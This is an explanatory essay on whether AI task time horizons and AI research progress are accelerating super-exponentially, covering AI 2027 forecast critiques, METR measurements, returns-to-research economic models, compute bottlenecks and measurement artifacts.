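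At the median setting, each doubling of the horizon requires 0.92 times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the one before. If effective compute grew at a steady rate, the horizon would become infinite after 12.5 times the current doubling time, compared with 10 times in the earlier forecast. The group also concluded that the 45% weight it had given to super-exponential growth was too low.

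Kokotajlo tested how much this assumption affected his results. Replacing it with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. But when he also shortened the doubling time to about 4 months, to match recent progress, the date moved up to 2030, which recovered about four of those five years.

Varying the same parameter over a wider range of settings produced METR's range of 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's analysis, suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to pin the parameter down. His own model leaves out time horizons and rules out intrinsic acceleration, but its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still late 2032. So a forecast of near-total automation within several years doesn't have to rely on doublings getting easier.

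### Objections to the curve

The formula d / (1 − k) doesn't contain the starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, the *AI 2027* curve therefore became infinite on the same date whether AI started with 15-minute tasks or one-nanosecond tasks. A Reddit user ran the forecast with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and it still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on the length of the tasks, not the date. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling from there had taken 10% less time than the one before, the first would have taken about 16 years, not 4.5 months. This answers the objection, but it also means that forecasters need a quite accurate estimate of the doubling time at the current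 horizon. If that estimate is 20% too low, the predicted time until the horizon becomes infinite will also be 20% too low.

The curve is still unrealistic near the point where it reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the hundredth takes about five minutes. Companies release new models weeks or months apart, so measured task length would probably jump from one model to the next. The forecast doesn't use this part of the curve because it stops at the task length needed for a superhuman coder.

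The *AI 2027* curve also matched the past badly when titotal ran it backward, partly because of a coding error. The error implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the speed it would have reached without AI help. After the AI Futures Project fixed the error, the super-exponential curve matched earlier horizons much better, and the exponential matched the earliest ones worse. Lifland admitted that the good match was largely luck, because he hadn't tested it before publishing. The fix alone delayed the median date by 9 months.

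Even a good fit would have been weak evidence. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's data almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit and said it relies more on the conceptual arguments. The case for this mechanism therefore depends on whether long tasks need few new skills.

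### A finite horizon may be enough

A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project blog argued that AI could surpass programmers with a finite horizon. A software engineer with a 40-year career might spend a quarter of it, or ten years, building software. An AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would then match anything one engineer could do in a lifetime. The horizon could continue doubling at the same rate long afterward, just as chess programs kept improving after they had beaten every human player.

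Kokotajlo replied with a simple model of why the horizon might still become infinite. It treats what a person or an AI achieves as a straight line that rises with the time spent on a task. The AI's line starts higher, because it can do more at once, but the person's line is steeper, because people make better use of extra time. If the AI starts with a lead of L, and the person gains h per hour and the AI gains a, the person catches up after

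L / (h − a) hours

This is the AI's time horizon, and it becomes infinite once a equals h. Suppose the lead is 10 and the person gains 10 per hour. An AI that gains 8 per hour has a horizon of 5 hours, and one that gains 9 has a horizon of 10 hours. One more improvement of the same size makes the horizon infinite.

Progress might instead close half of the remaining gap each time. The AI's gain per hour would then go from 8 to 9, 9.5 and 9.75, and its horizon would grow exponentially, from 5 hours to 10, 20 and 40. In this model, the horizon could become infinite, but whether it grows faster than exponentially on the way depends on how the gap closes.

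The physicist also objected that neither people nor AI improve on a task in a straight line forever. Kokotajlo agreed but said that curves that flatten out give the same overall picture. He also accepted that one could reasonably combine an exponential trend with a lower requirement for an automated coder.

This concession matters for forecasts because, if a finite horizon is enough to automate programming, the curve beyond that horizon doesn't affect when automation arrives. The fact that the horizon must become infinite someday is therefore no reason to expect automation sooner. Expecting it sooner requires the doublings before the required horizon to be getting easier.

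### A model in which doublings never get easier

In another simple model, a long task is a series of steps, and one mistake ruins it. With an error rate of e per step, the AI completes n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to one half when n is about 0.69 / e, so the 50% horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate. At an error rate of 1% the horizon is 69 steps, and at 0.5% it is about 138.

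If developers halve the error rate every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The growth is exponential at every length, because going from ten years to twenty requires the same halving of errors as going from one hour to two. The horizon is infinite only if the AI never makes a mistake.

If the AI catches and fixes a share c of its mistakes, only the rest are fatal, and the horizon becomes 0.69 / (e(1 − c)). Raising c from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and so does raising it from 95% to 97.5%. If c rises by the same number of percentage points each year, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the share of missed mistakes instead halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. As in Kokotajlo's model, the kind of growth depends on whether the AI's remaining weakness shrinks by a fixed amount or by a fixed proportion.

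A single error rate for all tasks doesn't match METR's data, however. It would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found that it was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about a fourteenth for Claude Opus 4.6. Some tasks must therefore be much more error-prone than others of the same length.

### Software that AI can check for itself

Greenblatt thinks horizons are already growing super-exponentially on programming tasks that are easy to check and require no new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). An AI can write tests for the software, then repeatedly run them and fix whatever fails. A poor decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, so c in the model above is close to 1. AI companies can also train their systems more easily on tasks that a computer can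 grade.

He estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks was between one month and several years. That was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected about 4 times. Partly because of this, he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Some of his evidence came from his own trials. He gave AI agents two software projects that would each take between 3 and 30 person-years, along with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. The agents appeared to do 3 to 12 months of useful work, but their code was poor, and he had to remind them to keep going and to clean it up. On an AI research task in which the hard part was finding good ideas, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress.

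These trials support the claim that an AI can work on very long tasks if it can recover from its mistakes. They are weaker evidence that task horizons are accelerating. A horizon 20 times as long as METR's is 4.3 doublings ahead, but it could be growing at the same steady rate. Showing acceleration would require testing a series of models on the same kind of task and finding that successive doublings took less time.

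Recovery also seems to work on only some tasks. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon for easily checked software would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. If a single error rate applied throughout, the 90% horizon would be only about 6.6 times shorter. A gap of a hundredfold or more suggests that the AI can keep going almost indefinitely on some projects but gets stuck early on others, and an automated coder would have to handle both.

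Much of the work at an AI company isn't easy to check either. Experiments can be expensive, and researchers need judgement to design and interpret them. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. Programming could therefore accelerate sharply where results are easy to test, while the rest of the job delays full automation.

### How to tell whether doublings are getting easier

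Identifying the mechanism from dates alone will take time. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach 51 hours after six months if it doubled every 3.6 months, and 53 hours if each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before. METR's figure of about 40 hours in November is a little below both. The two predictions differ by a factor of 1.4 after a year and by a factor of 3 after eighteen months, which is still smaller than the uncertainty in some of METR's estimates for single models.

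How an AI's success rate changes with task length could give an earlier sign. If its general skills work on projects of any length, its success rate should fall more slowly as tasks get longer, and eventually level off. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a flatter curve than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with a β of about 0.5 compared with 1. But Claude Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A flatter curve can also mean that the AI fails more often on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest.

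The most direct test is to compare time horizons with a measure of general capability that should not accelerate by itself, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each doubling of the horizon takes fewer index points as horizons grow from weeks to years, longer tasks are getting easier to reach. If each doubling takes the same number of points but the doublings come faster, AI progress in general has sped up. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reasoned this way in December 2025. He leaned against reading the recent speed-up in time horizons as super-exponential growth because benchmarks other than METR's had sped up too, which the argument about long tasks gives no reason to expect.

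## How AI doing AI research could produce accelerating growth

If AI progress in general is speeding up, one possible cause is that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is using AI systems for a growing share of its AI development, although none of them can yet design and build its own successor.

People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, and others only for research that needs no humans. A company can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement while its progress remains exponential.

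The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why an explosion might not follow. Each improvement adds research capacity but uses up an idea, and the next idea may be harder to find.

### More researchers against harder problems

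Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

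Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The researchers finish the second doubling in 1.5 months and the third in about 1.1 months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the number of researchers doubles.

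Economists use a more general model, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of computers, and let R be the amount of research input. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra input helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, since 2^0.6 is about 1.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research input doesn't change, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate to 71% of what it was.

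While people do the research, A can grow exponentially only if research input also grows exponentially, so that R^λ grows as fast as A^β. A then doubles λ/β times each time research input doubles. This ratio is the returns to research, r.

If AI does all the research, better software itself increases R, because the same computers can now do more research. With R proportional to A, the growth rate varies as

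A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens when β is 0.5, the first doubling takes three months and computing power stays fixed.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 20 doublings |
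|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 93% | 22 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 30 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% | 42 | 125 |

In the top row, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after 45 months. In the bottom row, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A small difference in λ has little effect at first but a large effect later.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 97% as long as the one before, instead of 93%.

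### Full automation also causes a single speed-up

When AI takes over the research, R jumps because there are suddenly far more researchers. Progress speeds up at that moment whatever the value of r, which determines only what happens afterwards.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much faster software progress would be if an AI company replaced every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. In their model, labour and computing power for experiments count equally, so a 30-fold increase in thinking speed makes software progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate work. Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers implied factors from 10 to 28. Davidson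 and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

After a jump like that, progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. They think this may be roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today with the help of growing computing power. If r were 3, the later doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Since a year of very rapid progress after automation is possible in both cases, we would have to check whether successive doublings get shorter to tell whether r is above 1.

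### Estimates of r

We can estimate r before full automation, because past human research also shows how much software improves when research input grows. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and software doubles every 8 months, r is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson trust the data on image recognition most. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growing number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

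These estimates cover only efficiency. AI also gains new abilities, and developers improve systems after the main training run, for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might double r, so their best guess was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing, because some past discoveries may have depended on ever larger experiments.

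Davidson and Houlden started from the same figure of 1.4 and made the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't find easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
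| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. The move from 3 to 1.7 uses an OpenAI study that measured progress at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of nine. Other steps are mostly judgement, such as doubling r for more capable AI after looking at small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without that adjustment, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow after automation.

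Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the starting value of r, which gives about a 60% chance that it starts above 1. They also assumed that r falls as software improves, so any acceleration eventually ends. In their simulations, which held computing power fixed, AI had about a 60% chance of making more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates within one year of full automation, and about a 20% chance of making more than ten years' worth.

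Cunningham and colleagues studied the current feedback, while humans still do much of the research. They calculated that progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the feedback would need to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is now for this to happen. They also saw evidence that the feedback was strengthening.

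The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concluded that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That is far above 1.7, although the two figures draw on much the same evidence. METR's researchers describe their calibration as a loose first draft and don't think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration.

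### What if experiments need more computing power?

AI can supply research labour, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power stays fixed, a growing number of AI researchers have to share it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how much this matters. They combined computing power K and labour L into research input:

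R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of computing power, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for fixed computing power, and growth accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only for its share of research input, 1−γ, so r × (1−γ) must be above 1. If labour and computing power have equal weights, r must be above 2. Davidson and Houlden assume this case, and their estimate of 1.2 already includes the reduction for labour's share.

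If σ is below 1, labour can't make up for missing computing power beyond a certain point. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equal, with equal weights, unlimited AI labour would only double R. With λ at 0.6, progress would become at most 1.5 times as fast, then slow again as ideas got harder to find. Lasting acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

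One paper tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. A company that can easily replace staff with computing power should respond by buying much more of it per employee. These companies did, which led to an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

But the largest AI systems also grew, so a company might need more computing power to run the same number of useful experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the size of the largest systems, they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

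Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate.

The disagreement depends largely on how big experiments need to be. If small ones are enough, better software helps because researchers can run more of them on the same computers. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson add that automated researchers could choose experiments more carefully, fix bugs beforehand and stop a run as soon as they had the answer.

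If only experiments near the full size of the best systems matter, more efficient software doesn't help in the same way. It makes each experiment more powerful, but it also raises the standard for what counts as full size. But Davidson and Houlden argue that fixed computing power might limit progress less than it seems, because companies' software has kept improving quickly even though they haven't been able to run many more full-size experiments over the years.

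Recent experience counts against the strictest version of the objection, that computing power is a hard limit on progress. Davidson argues that research labour has grown much faster because of AI while computing power has not, and that progress still roughly doubled in speed. Under a hard limit, the extra labour should have made little difference. This argument assumes that AI caused the speed-up, and companies could still reach such a limit later.

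### Efficiency and capability

The models above treat research as a single kind of work, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI thinks this is a mistake, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. As software improves, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and efficiency grows in proportion to A^η. Each has its own returns:

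efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

In this model σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When η is 1, the efficiency returns equal r in the simpler model. Growth keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, because the lower one eventually determines how fast growth is.

If AI becomes far more efficient but can't learn new tasks, the tasks it can do take almost no compute, and progress is limited by how fast humans do the rest. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computers have to cover more kinds of work, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

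Tadepalli estimated efficiency mainly from the decline in the computing power AI needs to reach a fixed score on difficult science questions, combined with three measures of training efficiency. The combined estimate is that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold.

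Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. Only 46% of the growth in time horizon counts toward the capability returns, because the rest came from more computing power, but the returns were still 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In 37%, only the capability returns were above 1, in 7% only the efficiency returns were, and in the remaining 7% neither was. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only cover what other researchers have published.

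The result depends most on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. The price of running openly available models suggests a 3.2-fold improvement each year. A study that retrained old systems with and without particular innovations implies only about 1.1-fold a year, excluding gains that appear only at larger scale. When the combinations are ranked by efficiency growth, acceleration continued in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

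This model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the true conditions could be stricter. On the other hand, it would count an AI that chose research directions better than any human only as a more efficient worker. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion often base their case on that ability, and Tadepalli's historical data can't show how much it would add.

Tadepalli's separation also shows how AI could automate programming without AI progress accelerating. In the 37% of combinations where only capability grows fast enough, AI keeps taking over more research tasks, but there is too little AI labour to stop progress from slowing.

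### Why the growth could become exponential again

The formulas so far assume that each improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test each new system before it can help. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fits before any date, so the formula can't reach infinity by then, however much each cycle adds. Growth can still be super-exponential as long as each cycle brings a larger proportional gain than the last. But Ord finds it plausible that each cycle will multiply AI's ability by about the same factor. In that case, growth goes through several phases.

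At first people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, research cycles get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Eventually the cycles can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally AI approaches some limit on its capability, and progress levels off.

In the earlier example, doublings start at six months and get 10% shorter each time, so the formula reaches infinity at month 60. If each doubling is one cycle and no cycle can take less than a month, AI reaches that minimum after 50 months and 17 doublings, and from then on it doubles once a month. By month 60 it has doubled 27 times, an enormous but finite improvement.

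Training time is the most obvious reason for a minimum generation time, since the largest systems can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think that AI companies could keep shortening their training runs. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better system. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way, but he doubts that they could approach zero. An AI can redesign the tools around a model within seconds, but the gains will probably run out quickly if the model never changes.

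Viewed as a whole up to its final levelling-off, Ord's curve is a gradual version of a single speed-up. Someone who measured only the middle phase would correctly find super-exponential growth but would be wrong to extend it indefinitely. Ord therefore warns that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether growth will continue toward infinity.

### Programming can come before strong feedback

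AI could automate programming long before it can sustain accelerating progress on its own. To see why, suppose AI supplies only part of the research input:

R = A^w × H^(1−w)

Here w is the weight of the work that AI does, and H stands for everything else, such as human judgement and computing power for experiments. The growth rate now varies as A^(λw−β) × H^(λ(1−w)). If H stays fixed, growth accelerates only if λw is greater than β, which means w must be greater than 1/r. When r is 1.2, w must be more than 83%. If r is below 1, growth doesn't accelerate even with full automation.

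In the next table, λ is still 0.6 and β is still 0.5, but H doubles every year as AI companies hire more people and buy more computers.

| Weight of the work AI does | Months for software to double in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 30% | 9.1 |
| 60% | 7 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 90% | Keeps shrinking |

If coding had a weight of 30%, automating all of it would shorten the long-run doubling time only from 10 months to 9.1. Progress would speed up further when AI took over the coding, but this burst would fade as ideas got harder to find. The weights are illustrative, and the formula probably overstates the effect because it assumes that enough coding can make up for a shortage of everything else. Still, the example shows that weak feedback can raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

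Forecasting automated coding therefore does not require assuming that r is above 1. The time horizon has been growing while humans direct the research and companies add computing power. Tadepalli estimates that added computing power accounts for more than half of the growth. If the time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, AI will reach year-long tasks by mid-2028.

The forecast may still depend on some feedback. Ideas get harder to find and companies can't keep multiplying their staff, so AI may have to do more of the research just to keep the doubling time constant, a possibility Naam also raises. This feedback would be weaker than the kind that makes growth accelerate without more people or computers.

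Forecasts of superintelligence soon after automated coding usually need more than an initial speed-up. In *AI 2027*, the median forecast left only eight months between a superhuman coder and an AI researcher far better than any person. Davidson and Houlden estimated that this gap equals about six years of AI progress at recent rates, so progress would have to average nine times its recent speed. In their median estimate, software progress initially becomes eight times as fast. Software accounts for about half of AI progress, so with computing power fixed, overall progress would be only four times as fast.

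The remaining difference could come from further acceleration, which requires r to be above 1, or from a much larger initial jump, since the top of their range would make overall progress 16 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*.

Davidson applied the same distinction to METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026. He concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster, so full automation was closer. To judge whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, he divided the feedback into three stages.

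For growth to accelerate, more capable AI first has to provide more research labour. Davidson came to think this effect was much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large increase in labour. The extra labour then has to increase total research effort despite limited computing power. Davidson changed his mind less about this step, since a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would struggle to find new ones without more computing power.

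Finally, the extra effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson became slightly more optimistic about this stage because some recent progress seemed to come from easier discoveries, such as those in reinforcement learning, where AI learns by trial and error. If AI didn't cause the recent speed-up, easier discoveries are a more likely explanation for it.

He still thought AI progress might or might not keep accelerating. Even if it didn't, he expected fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

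## Checking that the measure can show acceleration

If AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, the curve of measured progress should bend upward. But the units on the axis or the tasks in the test can also make the curve bend, and an accelerating formula will fit that kind of bend just as well. Forecasters therefore need to check the measure before they fit a curve to it.

### The same progress in different units

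Suppose an AI fails half the time on a fixed set of tasks, and its error rate then falls by ten percentage points a year. The table shows the error rate, its inverse (the average number of attempts per failure) and the base-2 logarithm of the inverse, which is the number of halvings needed to get from 100% to that error rate.

| Year | Error rate | Attempts per failure | Halvings from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
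| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 30% | 3.3 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 20% | 5.0 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 10% | 10.0 | 3.32 |

The error rate falls in a straight line. The number of attempts per failure grows super-exponentially, by 25% in the first year, then 33%, 50% and 100%, and becomes infinite in year 5. The number of halvings grows by about a third a year for three years, which could easily be mistaken for exponential growth.

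If the error rate halved every year, the number of attempts per failure would grow exponentially and the number of halvings would rise in a straight line. But the success rate would flatten as it approached 100%, so a chart of success rates would seem to show progress slowing.

Changing the units changes what "continuing at the same rate" means, though not when the AI actually reaches a given level. In year 2 of the table, a forecaster who extends the error rate in a straight line expects it to reach 10% in year 4. A forecaster who expects attempts per failure to keep growing by 33% a year expects the AI to reach that level almost two years later.

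The best unit depends on what people want from the AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants fewer errors in each batch. Once the AI gets nearly every batch right, better models hardly help this engineer. The second wants to hand over the longest task the AI can do with a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting from better models.

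Time horizon suits the second engineer and, when one mistake ruins a task, behaves like the number of attempts per failure.

Fogelson and colleagues also give a reason to expect the horizon to grow exponentially by default. In the usual scaling laws, an AI's average error in predicting text, L, falls as a power of its training compute C, so that L = A × C^(−α). If an answer takes T words or word fragments and each must be right, the error rate ε is roughly L × T when it is small. Taking logarithms gives

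log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

When compute (C) grows exponentially, the inverse error rate does too, so the logarithms of both rise in straight lines. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly linearly with log C, so a straight line on the index and a constant doubling time for the horizon can describe the same progress.

### Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In their simpler model,

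log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is the same for every AI. The function f converts that time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls. Their fuller model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

A more flexible curve always fits the data it was made from at least as well as a simpler one, so they tested theirs on tasks they had held back. Their curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

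The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. It is therefore much easier for an AI to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To see how this could look like acceleration, suppose a tenfold increase in task length normally adds one point of difficulty, but going from 3 minutes to 30 adds only 0.3 points. An AI that gains one point of ability every 20 months would take 20 months to get from 18 seconds to 3 minutes, 6 months to get to 30 minutes, and another 20 months to get to 5 hours. Its horizon would double every 6 months, then every 1.8 months, then every 6 months again. Even though the AI improved at a constant rate, someone who stopped measuring at 30 minutes would conclude that progress had more than tripled in speed, while someone who started at 3 minutes would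 see a sharp slowdown.

The leading models crossed this range at about the time progress first seemed to speed up. On METR's current tasks, two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 had horizons of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. The three-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues calculated for 2024 comes from the period in between.

METR's published curve largely avoids this distortion because its straight line passes through the flat stretch without following it. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and plotted them in place of time horizons. The result was almost identical to METR's curve (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR's figure for a model in the flat range may therefore be the wrong task length but still accurately show how much more able the model is than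 earlier ones. If the published curve bends in 2024, the flat stretch is probably not the reason.

Their curve also helps test the argument that long tasks need few new skills. If this makes later doublings easier, f should flatten as tasks get longer. Between 30 minutes and about a day, f is close to straight, so METR's tasks show no sign of easier doublings so far. This doesn't refute Lifland, who expects a substantial effect only once horizons reach weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could become unusually flat or steep on longer tasks, and that checking a straight-line model wouldn't reveal it. A flat stretch would make horizons accelerate even if AI weren't improving any faster, while a steep one would hide a real speed-up.

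### Too few long tasks

A test can't separate two AIs that both solve nearly everything in it. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5 by lowering its highest plausible horizon from 4.4 times METR's estimate to 2.3 times. But in a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, and the 16-hour warning followed in May. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours.

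Repeated runs don't make up for a shortage of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI either succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of the tasks it attempted. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. Running an AI eight times on one task is therefore much less informative than running it once on each of eight tasks.

As a rough calculation, suppose an AI solves about half of 31 equally long tasks. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, as they roughly did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the true horizon could be anywhere from about half to twice the estimate. If the odds fall by only about 30% per doubling, as METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the range widens to between about a quarter of the estimate and four times the estimate. An error that large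 in the last model on a chart can make the trend seem to bend when it doesn't, or hide a real bend.

The direction of the error depends on how analysts treat the strongest models. If they leave these models out or record them all at 16 hours, the curve flattens, which hides any acceleration. If they use the estimates unadjusted, a few lucky successes can push the end of the curve far upward, because the fitted horizon has no upper limit.

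Statistical choices also matter more near the limit. The modelling mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 had raised its horizon estimates for recent models more than for earlier ones, which made the recent speed-up look slightly larger than it was.

### Long tasks with estimated times

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the other 26 would take them. METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, and METR acknowledged this in its note on the limits of time horizons.

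Suppose the estimates for long tasks are twice as high as they should be. Correcting them would barely change horizons of an hour or less, but it would reduce a measured horizon of 16 hours to 8. The longest horizon METR measured rose from about 1 hour in early 2025 to 16 hours about 14 months later, which is four doublings of 3.5 months each. With the correction, it would be three doublings of 4.7 months each.

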